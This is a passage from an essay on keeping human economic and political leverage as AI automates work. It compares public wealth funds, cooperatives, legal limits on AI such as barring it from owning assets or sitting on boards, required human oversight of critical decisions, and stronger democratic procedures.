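| Capital for everyone | Their own shares | They sell, or courts stop enforcing their claims |
| Common ownership | A say in running the machines | Managers or officials take over the decisions |
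| Limits on AI | Jobs and decisions reserved for people | Companies evade the limits, or rival countries ignore them |
| Stronger democracy | More influence over all of these | Governments stop obeying elections |

The two sides overlap more here than their forecasts would suggest. Drago and Laine support both a public wealth fund that must pay citizens a fixed percentage and a constitutional duty for governments to meet basic needs. Alaska's experience is a reason to write the payment into the constitution too, since a constitutional right to the dividend would have blocked Governor Walker's veto.

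Drago and Laine disagree with many socialists about common ownership. They reject putting AI under one central authority, citing the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary concentration of power gave Stalin the means to rule by terror. Bastani's cooperatives avoid that danger by spreading ownership widely. But a worker cooperative belongs to the people who work in it, and a fully automated plant has no workers. Its owners would have to be local residents or citizens in general, who would know much less than workers do about what happens inside.

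Proposals to limit AI come mainly from safety writers. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Kulveit and colleagues would require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI to subsidize human participation in important sectors. They expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. A post-work writer would also ask why anyone should subsidize jobs that machines could do. The best answer is that the jobs would be worth having for the leverage they provide, even if the work itself were pointless, though it is hard to ask someone to do pointless work for that reason.

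Everyone in this debate wants stronger democratic control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative procedures, and AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests. They warn against simply holding more referendums, since AI-made content could shape what voters want. Post-work writers can add that people who were free all day would have time to attend meetings, read budgets and organize, which few workers manage now. That would be a gain, provided voters could still remove officials, or the machines that had replaced them, through elections.
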